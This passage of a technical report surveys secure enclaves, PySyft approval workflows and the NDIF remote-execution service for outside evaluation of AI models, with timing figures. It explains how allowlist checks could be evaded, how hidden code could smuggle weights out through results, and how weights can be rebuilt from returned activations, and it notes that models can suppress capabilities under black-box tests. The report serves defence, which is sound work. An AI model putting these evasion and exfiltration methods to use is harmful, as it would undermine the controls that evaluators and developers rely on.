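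Suppose a hook records activations at layer 40, and the researcher changes the number to 41. If the script is part of the measured image, this happens:

1. A reviewer at the developer reads the change and approves it.
2. One party rebuilds the image, and the other rebuilds it to confirm the hash.
3. The developer adds the new measurement to the key service's policy.
4. The team restarts the confidential VM from the new image, and the VM goes through attestation again.
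5. The key service releases the key, and the VM decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPUs.

The key service cannot make an exception for small edits, because the new hash does not reveal whether the edit changed a layer number or added a line that copies out the weights.

The last two steps need little human work. Attestation takes seconds at most, and loading 400 GB of weights takes 1 to 30 minutes at the rates given earlier, depending on the loader. The review and the policy change depend on people being available.

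Frequent policy changes are also a security problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model, so a developer will want few people to have that right. If an approved image turns out to have a flaw, an attacker can start it and receive the key as long as its measurement is still on the list. A team that produces 30 images a day leaves 30 old entries on the list each day unless the developer removes them promptly.

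In this example, the researcher could have avoided all five steps by making the layer number an input to the script, because the measurement covers the software, not the data it receives later. The developer would then have to approve the script for every layer number it accepts, which is easy here but harder when the input is code.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

In 2026, NVIDIA published *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a design for companies that want to run another company's model on servers they control. In the process described in its chapter *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The platform operator prepares the server, turns on CC mode and starts the VM.

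The image holds the inference server, the attestation software, GPU libraries and a few startup and monitoring components. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* rules out anything else and turns off remote login. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* sets out what each kind of update requires:

| Change | Required before the key service releases production keys |
|---|---|
| Firmware, hypervisor or driver | Check that NVIDIA supports the new version and update the expected values |
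| VM image or a service in it | Record new measurements, approve the policy change and keep the old values for a rollback |
| Model weights or their key | Register the new file and retire old keys |
| Verifier or key service | Run attestation tests that should pass and others that should fail |

Under these rules, a research team in the customer's position could send prompts but could not add a hook, because only the model provider builds the image. NVIDIA also leaves training and fine-tuning out of the design's scope. If a team did fine-tune the model, the new weights would presumably need registering before another session could load them.

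A version for confidential containers handles the workload's image separately from the base system, according to its *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*. This could leave much less to rebuild, but each changed image still needs a new registration.

The tested setup is also modest for frontier research. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes validation on servers with eight RTX Pro 6000 cards and about 760 GiB of GPU memory in total. The FP8 weights of GLM-5.1 would take about 693 GiB of that, and the cards have no NVLink for exchanging results. The list of supported GPUs includes the H200 and B200 but not the B300.

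### Designs that need fewer approvals

One way to reduce approvals is to leave whatever changes often out of the measurement. Google Cloud already does this with firmware. One of its measurements records the firmware's version but not the whole file, so that routine updates do not break attestation, as Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* explains. The same idea can work for research code, but both sides then have to trust something other than the measurement:

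| Design | What a code change requires | What the developer must trust | What the research team must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed base with approved scripts | Review of the new script | The reviewers, and the base software to refuse other scripts | The base software, and the reviewers who see its methods |
| Sandboxed interpreter | No review | The sandbox and its limits on output | The sandbox to run scripts correctly and keep them private |
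| Fixed menu of operations | No review if the menu covers the change | That no combination of operations reveals the weights | That the operations work as described |
| Mock model for development | No review until the real run | That the mock gives away no secrets | That the mock resembles the real model closely enough |

With a fixed base, the measured image contains the model loader, the libraries and a small program that runs a script only after the required parties have approved it. The weights stay loaded between scripts, and the team can run a new script without rebuilding the image, restarting, releasing the key again or changing the key policy.

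Attesting only the base does not show which scripts ran. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) similarly treats measuring a VM but not the applications inside it as a less complete level of adoption. To show which scripts ran, the base program could keep a signed log with the hash of each one.

Automatic approval can replace some manual reviews. *Syft Reviewer Allowlist*, a tool from OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops PySyft, approves jobs from listed senders and jobs whose code exactly matches something already approved. Exact matching helps with repeated runs, but even a one-line edit needs a new review unless the sender is listed. Listing a sender removes the review delay, but then anyone who takes over that sender's account can run any code.

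A sandbox lets the team run unreviewed code by blocking the code's access to the network, files and weights. Blocking access to the weights is difficult for interpretability work because a standard PyTorch hook receives the layer itself as well as its activations, and can read the weights from the layer. A safe sandbox would probably run the hook in a separate process and pass it only the activations.

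This separation would be slow on eight H200s because processes cannot share GPU memory under Protected PCIe. Activations would have to be copied to the CPU and, for steering, back to the GPU. At 30 to 40 microseconds per copy, steering all 78 layers of GLM-5 this way would add about 5 milliseconds to each decode pass, not including the time to run the hooks.

The sandbox also has to limit how much data it outputs, as with logs, because a script could hide weights among the numbers it returns. But 1 MB per run would hold only about one GLM-5 token's activations across all layers, so the team would have to do nearly all its analysis inside the enclave.

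A fixed menu offers operations such as recording a layer, adding a steering vector or training a probe. The developer reviews these operations once, and the team chooses the layers, vectors and prompts. Some remote-execution services offer a more flexible version called an intervention graph, which describes an experiment as a series of operations on the model's internals. A menu suits standard evaluations, but a team that invents a new method must wait for the developer to add it.

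A mock model has the same interface as the real one but contains no secrets. The team can use it to find typos, wrong array sizes and crashes, either on its own machine or on a confidential GPU in developer-tools mode. The team cannot use a mock with random weights to test whether a steering vector changes the model's behaviour, so an open-weight model with a similar design is a better stand-in for developing methods. Edits the team makes in response to results from the real model will still need approval.

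### The PySyft workflow

PySyft combines a fixed base, approved scripts and mock models. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure for an evaluation in which the developer wants to hide its model and the evaluator wants to hide its test prompts:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts and pays for a GPU enclave that runs PySyft.
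3. Both connect from a Python session and request an attestation report.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, either side can upload a mock model or mock benchmark, which the other downloads for testing. They can skip this step if they use a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its private data and its code, with parts of the code redacted if it wishes.
6. Each side downloads and reviews the other's redacted code. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an allowlist. Each side then sends its approval to the enclave.
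7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they chose when submitting it.

An earlier version also let researchers attach policies to their code, covering its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) adds that both sides could check a shared log of everything that happened in the project.

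Human review matters a great deal because a malicious script that passes it could take over the server. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), this was possible in PySyft up to version 0.9.5, which ran approved code inside its own server process without isolating it. The Gemini pilot used version 0.10, which the advisory does not list as affected.

### Hidden code and the allowlist

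The allowlist is based on the idea that secret code is made of ordinary operations. A developer may want to hide how its model arranges attention, but the hidden code still adds, multiplies and reshapes arrays. If that code can call only PyTorch functions that do arithmetic and cannot use the network, it has no direct way to send the evaluator's prompts to the developer. The evaluator can hide its scoring method in the same way.

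This works best for a model written in plain PyTorch. Even then, ordinary matrix multiplications usually run in NVIDIA's closed-source cuBLAS library, but both sides already have to trust NVIDIA for the GPU.

Fast inference code is much harder to check. It often uses custom GPU kernels that merge several operations, such as the combined all-reduce and normalisation kernel described earlier. Such a kernel is a single function that does not match any entry on an allowlist, so the evaluator would have to either inspect its source, which may contain optimisations the developer wants to hide, or accept it on trust.

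In the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues judged that replacing Gemini's proprietary functions with open-source ones would take too much engineering work, so the parties could not inspect or allowlist all of the code. The evaluation institute AVERI knew this and accepted the setup. Running hidden code restricted to an allowlist therefore remains unproven for a proprietary model like Gemini.

A developer could write a second, simpler version of its inference code for outside research. It would be slower, but researchers who use hooks usually give up CUDA graphs and many other optimisations anyway. The developer would have to show that the simpler version gives nearly the same outputs as the production system, since otherwise researchers would be studying a slightly different model.

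An allowlist does not control what the results contain. If hidden evaluation code can read the weights, it can use permitted arithmetic to encode some of them in a list of scores. The developer would still need to limit the size and format of the results, as with a sandbox. The way syft-restrict checks code also does not appear to be publicly documented in detail. The details matter because Python programs can choose which function to call while they run, and unless the tool forbids this, a check of the source text is easy to evade.

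### How reviews affect the pace of research

The 2024 pilot gives a rough idea of how long one approval takes. The participants, all on the same call, needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run one small computation. Moving the data and running the code took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the remaining time, about 27 minutes, was human work. Some of that work was writing the code, which any project needs, but a realistic experiment would take longer to review than this test of GPT-2 on five rows of data.

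The table's figures are hypothetical and assume a project with 100 code changes. In the last two rows, a mock model handles 80 of the changes, and a fixed menu then covers 15 of the remaining 20.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Time per review | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live review of every change | 100 | 27 minutes | 45 hours |
| Next-day review of every change | 100 | 1 working day | 100 working days |
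| Mock model, then next-day review | 20 | 1 working day | 20 working days |
| Mock model and fixed menu, then next-day review | 5 | 1 working day | 5 working days |

These delays exceed the slowdown from CC mode. A ten-minute experiment with hooks would take about four minutes longer at the 38% overhead measured on eight H200s, while even a live review would add 27 minutes. Trask and colleagues also identify code review and legal agreements as the main bottleneck, rather than computing overhead.

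The totals are for a team that waits for each answer before submitting its next change. A team could instead submit several variants together or analyse earlier results while waiting, but this helps less when each experiment depends on the previous one. With next-day reviews and five working days of access, a team running dependent experiments could try only about five versions of its code on the real model.

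## What evaluation pilots have run and reported

The 28-minute approval comes from a 2024 pilot, which appears to have published the only timing of the whole process, from writing an evaluation to receiving its result. Later teams have run much larger models in enclaves, and one project protected material that was actually secret. However, the evaluators in that project saw only the model's answers, and the only team that examined a large model's internals used publicly downloadable weights.

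### GPT-2 and five rows of data

OpenMined ran the 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 in place of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests. GPT-2 has at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it used only a small part of the enclave's single H100.

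Each organisation kept its real asset and a mock version on its own small cluster. The enclave ran on a Microsoft Azure machine with AMD SEV-SNP. Both organisations had to approve the connections and change their firewall rules. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the mocks. Once both organisations had approved the evaluation, the enclave fetched the real model and data and sent the result only to that researcher.

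This arrangement would hide a developer's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer, but the researcher could still see the model's full architecture. Trask and colleagues were already working on hiding that too, because a developer would want to keep the architecture of a real model secret.

Participants said the process showed them too much technical detail. On the call, some mentioned the lock icon that browsers use to mark a secure connection, and in their feedback participants asked for a similarly simple sign that a result from an enclave is sound.

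The team had planned to assess trust, usability and bureaucratic burden, which they defined as the time each organisation needed to approve the pilot internally. They published no figure for approval time. It could easily have been the largest delay, since the 28 minutes cover only a call that everyone had already agreed to join.

### A safety audit without a GPU

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tried an arrangement in which the developer does not review the auditor's code. The auditor shows its code and questions only to a regulator. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox and releases a single overall result, with a signed record that ties the result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. Users can later check that a service runs the same model the auditor tested.

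The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, so the team chose a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compressed it to four bits per number. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarisation and toxic replies. The model and the benchmarks were public, so the test put no secrets at risk.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
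|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, throughput was only 10% lower in the enclave than outside it. The price per token was still more than twice as high, because a Nitro enclave uses only some of a machine's cores and the customer pays for all of them.

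The lack of a GPU mattered far more. At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the L40S. Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio is for four ordinary CPU cores. At their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference.

The paper attributes the small differences between the three CPU runs to random sampling. The GPU run scored higher at least partly because it used the uncompressed model. Compression is a problem for an audit because the model being tested is weaker than the one the developer would probably deploy. The design's attested compression step proves that the compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike.

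The team also had trouble with memory. Nitro enclaves have no permanent storage, so files take up memory, and a running image can need several times its own size in memory. They had to send the weights in after start-up, which took up to two minutes. They found that many confidential-computing platforms have limited documentation and few easy-to-use libraries.

They expected a version on confidential GPUs to have an overhead as low as fivefold. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for prompt-based tests, since the single-H100 studies described earlier found throughput losses of 4 to 17.5%.

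### Gemini and prompts that no model had seen

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced evaluations in which both the model developer and the evaluator had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that a benchmark loses its value if a model has already seen the questions. An evaluator that tests a proprietary model through the developer's API has to send the developer the questions and trust it not to keep them.

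The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

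The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with one 80 GB H100 and an Intel processor using TDX. Google sent the weights to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and its own serving program ran the model there. PySyft managed the approvals. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff then graded. Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the evaluators did not see the weights.

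In the general design that Trask and colleagues describe, the enclave computes the scores and releases only summary figures. AVERI received the full answers instead and apparently graded them outside the enclave. The pilot therefore did little to test secret scoring code, which the design is also meant to support.

The model that OpenMined and Google call "frontier-class" fits on one GPU. Google does not publish the model's size. At one byte per parameter, the GPU could hold fewer than 80 billion parameters, about a ninth of the 744 billion in GLM-5.1.

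### What the participants found difficult

The technical report on the Gemini pilot has co-authors from AVERI, MLCommons, Google, OpenMined and the Singapore institute, so the limits it describes are reported by the participants. One limit was that the team could not replace some proprietary code in Gemini, which left the evaluators' inspection incomplete.

The evaluators also relied on Google for both the machine and the signed attestation report. In the 2024 pilot, by contrast, a third company's cloud hosted the enclave, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. Google publishes the expected measurements for the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it, though they cannot reproduce the builds. Isaac and colleagues write that Google can verify cryptographically that both sides' data stays private, but the evaluators' assurance of this depends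 on trusting Google's signature.

The participants report that the evaluations needed a lot of coordination between people. They want a standard process that checks the enclave with almost no human work, which they compare to the browser's lock icon. Participants had asked for the same thing in 2024, so the newer version of PySyft evidently had not solved the problem.

MLCommons had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Google's Confidential Space. It also had to protect its prompts, which data providers had written under strict non-disclosure terms. Even members of its own working groups did not have broad access to them.

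OpenMined describes more everyday obstacles from nearly ten years of such projects. Organisations do not want new openings in their firewalls, and they update their software at different times. They may disagree about whom to trust with a shared machine. Their programmers have to write code for models and data they are not allowed to see. The Gemini pilot had to involve Google's security, legal and engineering staff.

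*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* was written by a designer who led OpenMined's PyGrid platform and held interviews and workshops with AI labs, nonprofit groups, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023. It describes the main friction as "interpretive and organizational". Even when the enclave worked as intended, people struggled to work out how the system would enforce an agreed policy and what a low-level security guarantee meant for them.

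The designer's prototypes included a voting screen for approving code and a simplified view of an evaluation's progress. This work influenced the 2024 pilot, but it provides little evidence about running large models. NVIDIA opened CC mode for early access only in July 2023, so few of the people interviewed could have used a confidential GPU.

### Are people the main bottleneck?

Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review now hold back double-blind evaluations more than computing overhead does. Their overhead figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 post on NVIDIA's technical blog, not from measurements in the pilot. The study of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B described earlier is a closer comparison because it also used an H100 with TDX on Google Cloud. It found throughput losses of 15% and 17.5% under heavy load.

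The conclusion is probably still right for tests like these. Even if CC mode had caused half of the 71 seconds of transfer and computation in the 2024 pilot, it would have added only about 36 seconds to a 28-minute process. A model that fits on one GPU also avoids the problems with NVLink and with traffic between servers.

The evidence for the conclusion is thin, however. The 2026 report supports it by citing the 2024 pilot, and neither account gives the number of hours participants spent on legal agreements. The obstacle the 2026 team could not overcome was also an engineering problem, because proprietary operations left the review incomplete.

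For longer or more demanding experiments, CC mode could add more delay than review does. A review takes about the same time whether the approved code runs for a minute or a week, while the delay from CC mode grows with running time. The table shows how long an experiment would have to run on ordinary hardware for CC mode to add as much time as one review. The first row uses the figure from NVIDIA's post, and the others use measurements from earlier sections.

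| Workload | Added time in CC mode | Running time to match a 27-minute review | Running time to match an 8-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on one H100, NVIDIA's figure | 5% | 9 hours | 160 hours |
| Prompts on one H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% | 2.1 hours | 38 hours |
| Hooks in GLM-5.1 on eight H200s | 33% | 1.3 hours | 24 hours |
| LoRA on Llama 3.3 70B with eight B300s | 42% | 1.1 hours | 19 hours |

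Many prompt-based tests finish well before these limits. A fine-tuning run that normally takes three days would take about 30 hours longer in CC mode, a longer delay than a review lasting one working day.

A project on several servers could face delays that no pilot has encountered. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of many H100 or B200 machines as their next step, along with software that hides the model's architecture. In 2024, they had also asked how a cluster of enclaves would schedule large jobs, and how the parties would track the jobs' progress and agree on computing costs.

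Research on a model's internals also creates more work for reviewers. An evaluator can send thousands of new prompts through a program both sides have already approved, but a new kind of hook is new code that needs review. Human review could therefore remain the main bottleneck in this research too, though the pilots so far do not show this.

The difference matters because many evaluators want more than the model's answers. Trask and colleagues list reading activations, steering the model and checking each token's probability among the reasons evaluators ask for weights. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, black-box tests cannot reliably detect capabilities that a model suppresses or dangerous knowledge that its developer failed to fully remove.

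Pour Demain's test with GLM-5.1 is the closest to this kind of research. It timed the hooks and demonstrated controls on what data could leave the enclave. The planned system would also let evaluators study gradients and expert routing, but the published timings cover only the vllm-lens setup. Because the model's weights are public, no developer had to review the code or sign an agreement.

McCann-Sayles and Verma conclude that research software works well enough in CC mode even without being adapted for it. Their timings on eight H200s support this for speed, but they did not study how easily researchers could work this way.

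### Missing evidence on usability

None of these pilots appears to have followed researchers through a whole project. A typical experiment might need several corrections, and reviewers might not be available to approve them right away. For planning, a team would want to know how long it usually takes to get from an idea to a result, with the time spent on approval, loading and computation listed separately.

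The published accounts also contain almost nothing about failed runs. A team with a week of access needs to know how often attestation fails, how often a reviewer rejects code and how long it takes to recover from a crash. Trask and colleagues do not report the number of prompts, the running time or any failures in the Gemini evaluations, so their account is little help in planning another one.

Some of this information should be easy to collect from the shared log that PySyft already kept in 2024. If the entries include times, the participants could publish the length of each review and the number of attempts without revealing the code or the results.

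A direct comparison would be even more useful. The same researchers could do similar interpretability tasks on an ordinary server and in an enclave while an observer recorded where they lost time. An open-weight model would suffice, and even a handful of researchers working for a week could show whether reviews, slow inference or missing debugging tools caused the most trouble.

The pilots compare as follows, ordered by how much of the model's behaviour or internals the evaluators could study:

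| Pilot | Model and parameters | Hardware | Access | Secrets at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 billion | Processor only | One overall result per test | None |
| OpenMined, UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion | One H100 | Results of approved inference code | None |
| AVERI and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size unpublished | One H100 | Prompts and answers | Weights and prompts |
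| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion | Eight H200s | Activations, through hooks | None |

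## Remote-execution services for interpretability

Researchers can also study a large model's internals without an enclave by sending their experiments to a model that stays on its host's ordinary servers. The main example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free academic service that Northeastern University develops with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes the service and NNsight, the Python library researchers use to access it.

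The developers of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) built it because interpretability research was not keeping up with the size of new models. In 2024, the median newly released open-weight model had 10.3 times as many parameters as the median model in the interpretability papers they surveyed. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF through a $9 million award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

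NDIF hosts only open-weight models, so it has no secret weights to protect. A developer running the same kind of service for a proprietary model would have to add protections for the weights.

### From a script to an intervention graph

Activation patching is a standard experiment that copies an activation from one prompt into the model's processing of another. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ask Llama 3.1 8B which city the Colosseum is in and, in a separate prompt, which city the Louvre is in. Replacing the Louvre prompt's activation at layer 5 with the Colosseum prompt's changes the model's answer about the Louvre from Paris to Rome. The activation at that layer evidently carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

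In NNsight, the experiment takes about four lines:

```python
with model.trace([colosseum, louvre], remote=True):
    hidden = model.model.layers[5].output[0]
    hidden[1, louvre_end] = hidden[0, colosseum_end]
    city = model.lm_head.output[1, -1].argmax().save()
```

The third line overwrites the activation, and the fourth picks the most likely next token and marks it for return. The code then runs as follows:

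1. NNsight loads a "meta" version of the model on the researcher's computer. This has the names and shapes of all the model's parts but no weights.
2. Inside the `with` block, NNsight records the operations without carrying them out. The result is an intervention graph, a list of operations with links that show which results each one needs.
3. If the researcher wishes, NNsight checks the graph with fake tensors, which have a shape and a data type but contain no numbers. This catches mistakes such as mismatched array sizes before anything reaches the server.
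4. At the end of the block, NNsight converts the graph to JSON, a common text format, and sends it to NDIF with the prompts. NDIF puts the request in a queue for the chosen model.
5. The server runs the model and carries out the graph's operations at the layers where they attach. Links called getters copy values from the model into the graph, and links called setters put changed values back.
6. The server deletes each intermediate value once no later operation needs it. The researcher's computer then downloads the values marked with `save()`.

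The graph cannot contain loops, so an experiment needs a second pass to change layer 5 based on the output of layer 20. NNsight can bundle several passes into one request, called a session, which researchers can use to train a probe or a LoRA adapter on the server.

When a model is split across several GPUs, each GPU receives the whole graph. The server assembles the complete activation, applies the researcher's operations and splits the result across the GPUs again. The same four lines therefore work on any model NDIF hosts, regardless of size.

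Very little data crosses the network in this experiment:

| Data | Direction | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model, without weights | To the researcher, once | Kilobytes |
| Two prompts and the intervention graph | To the host | Kilobytes |
| Notice that the run has finished | To the researcher | Bytes |
| The predicted token | To the researcher | Bytes |

The 8 KB activation and the 16 GB of weights stay on the server. The amount returned depends on what the researcher saves. If the script saved the model's complete output, the server would return about 6 MB, made up of a score for each of about 128,000 possible tokens at every position in both prompts.

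Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, sends activations to the researcher's machine for editing and then back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that, on a 60 MB/s network, Petals and NDIF ran ordinary inference at similar speeds, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

### Models, access and speed

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each, an older 48 GB GPU. It marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which presumably means they are already loaded. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, are "warm". Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB in BF16, so the H200 server could not hold both models at once. A team that wants to use either model may have to wait for it to load.

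Researchers can also ask NDIF to load other open models, including checkpoints, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Of the models named there, DeepSeek R1 is close in size to GLM-5.1 and the rest are much smaller.

NDIF's access rules are not entirely consistent. *Get Started* offers a free key and describes all the models as open for public use, but *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded hardware to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone else can install the same open-source software on their own machines.

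Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts. They compared NDIF with loading and running the model directly on a server with four H100s:

| Model | Setup, direct | Setup, NDIF | Patching, direct | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 s | 0.52 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.70 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

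NDIF's reported improvement in running time for models with 3 billion parameters or more depends on counting the time to load the model. Patching itself was slower on NDIF at every size, usually by 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, because of communication with the server. A team that kept Llama 70B loaded on its own GPUs would spend less total time than on NDIF after about 114 runs, or after about eight with the 8B model. Putting many passes into one session should shift the comparison in NDIF's favour, since communication delays would occur less often.

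Sharing the service also means waiting for other users. In a test with up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. At the time, NDIF handled requests one after another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to combine several users' experiments in one batch, which should shorten the wait.

### Engineering advantages over an enclave

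A host that runs the model on ordinary servers avoids most of the problems described in earlier sections:

| | Remote service | Enclave running a team's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Time added by CC mode | None | 33 to 38% with hooks on eight H200s |
| Models that need several servers | Direct transfers between GPUs | Slow route through the processors |
| Loaded copies of the model | One for many teams | Usually one per team |
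| Profilers and debuggers | Available to the host | Mostly disabled |
| Experiments | Operations the service supports | Any code the developer approves |

The speed advantage is limited because NNsight also attaches hooks to the layers a researcher wants to study. A service with ordinary PyTorch hooks still cannot use CUDA graphs, so it avoids only the delay that CC mode adds.

Teams can save money by sharing one loaded model. A typical experiment may use the GPUs for a few seconds, after which the researcher spends several minutes reading the result. In an enclave reserved for one team, expensive GPUs would sit idle during that time. Sharing doesn't provide this saving for full fine-tuning, because a team that changes all the weights needs its own copy of the model.

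Researchers lose some freedom in return. A custom GPU kernel would be harder to run, but most published interpretability methods should work because NNsight supports all 217 basic PyTorch tensor operations, including those needed for gradients. NDIF's documentation lists the Python modules allowed in remote experiments, which suggests that requests can now include some ordinary Python code. If so, the server needs isolation as well as a list of permitted operations.

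Researchers also cannot profile the host's machine, but the host's staff can, using any of NVIDIA's tools. Researchers can develop an experiment on a small model on their own computer, then run almost the same code on a large one by changing the model's name and adding `remote=True`. In an enclave, a mock model serves the same purpose as the small model, but the final script usually still needs approval.

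### What the host can see and change

The host of a remote service can read the prompts, the intervention graph and the results. This hardly matters for most academic work on open models, but it is a serious problem when the host is the developer of the model being tested, because the developer could train the next version to pass the same tests. The intervention graph could reveal even more than the prompts, since it shows which layers the evaluator considers suspicious and how the evaluator looks for deception or hidden capabilities.

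*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. A remote service protects only the developer's information. Google DeepMind (2026) notes that developers have long relied on contracts and promises not to log prompts. These may be enough when both sides trust each other, but the evaluator has no technical way to check that the developer keeps its promise.

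The researcher also cannot verify which model the host ran. The host could run an older checkpoint or a compressed version, perhaps by accident. A researcher who doubts a result from an open model can run a few prompts on another copy and compare the activations, but has no other copy of a proprietary model to compare against.

An enclave avoids this problem through attestation, and McCann-Sayles and Verma list certainty about the weights among the main benefits for auditors.

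### How returned activations can reveal weights

Keeping the weights on the host's server does not keep them secret if researchers can download enough activations. In each matrix multiplication, a layer multiplies an input vector *x* by a weight matrix *W* to produce an output *y*. NNsight lets researchers read both *x* and *y*. If they collect the inputs for many tokens as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*, then

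*Y* = *WX*, and therefore *W* = *YX*⁻¹

The second step needs only as many independent inputs as there are numbers in each input vector. For a square matrix at GLM-5's width of 6,144, that means 6,144 tokens, with about 75 MB of inputs and 75 MB of outputs. Rounding would make the result less exact, but using more tokens would reduce the error.

Recovering a whole model this way would be much harder. When a recording has one vector per layer, each vector results from many matrix multiplications and other operations, so the simple equation no longer applies. Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model also processes only some of the tokens. But the amount of data is no obstacle. The FP8 weights of GLM-5 take up 744 GB, and recording every layer produces that much data after about 780,000 tokens, far fewer than many interpretability studies use.

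A proprietary service would therefore have to return conclusions, such as a probe's score or the change in an answer, instead of raw activations wherever possible. It could also limit the total data each team receives. A team that may download only 1 GB can recover at most a small part of a 744 GB model, whatever method it uses. An enclave that releases activations needs the same limits.

The developer would have to change two other features of NDIF. NNsight users can work with a copy of the model's parameters, which is harmless when the weights are public. The meta model also gives them the complete architecture, which many developers keep secret.

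### Access to proprietary models

No AI developer appears to offer outside researchers a general service like NDIF for a proprietary model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to adopt their approach, which they consider technically feasible, but NDIF still describes the commercial services for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as offering only black-box access.

Some developers may already have most of the necessary software. Anthropic built an internal system called Garçon, which lets its researchers inspect and change large models on a remote cluster. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Garçon runs arbitrary code, so users cannot safely share one copy of a model and each needs a separate one. Developers may trust employees to run arbitrary code, but outside researchers would probably need a restricted version of the system.

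McCann-Sayles and Verma write that leading developers also sometimes make private arrangements to give deeper access to the evaluation group METR and to the American and British government institutes. The level of access varies, and these arrangements are not open to other researchers.

A framework from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, helps show what a developer would be agreeing to. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts and had support from Google. It reserves the term white-box for full access to the weights, architecture and training data. A remote service or enclave that returned activations but hid the weights would be grey-box. NDIF comes closer to white-box access, although the framework covers only closed models.

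Hurel and colleagues also list seven security risks. A remote service reduces the risk of direct model theft because researchers never receive the weights. It does less to prevent capability reconstruction, since a team could train an imitation on what it downloads. Two other risks, credential compromise and access persistence, deserve particular attention in a service accessed over the internet. Someone who steals a researcher's key could run the same experiments, and an account might stay active after a project ends.

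The framework's principles include giving each user only the access they need, minimising data and setting time limits. A remote service could apply these by giving each project its own list of permitted operations, capping downloads and issuing keys that expire.

### A fixed interface inside an enclave

A hybrid system would keep the remote service's simple interface but run the model in an enclave. The researcher would send a request, and software inside the enclave would carry it out and return a limited result. The cloud provider could not read the experiment, and neither could the developer if it had no access to the enclave's inputs and logs.

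*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes such a design. Its Evaluation Instrumentation Interface would give evaluators a standard set of signals from inside the model without exposing the weights. A separate system would control everything that leaves the enclave, to limit how much of the model an evaluator could reconstruct.

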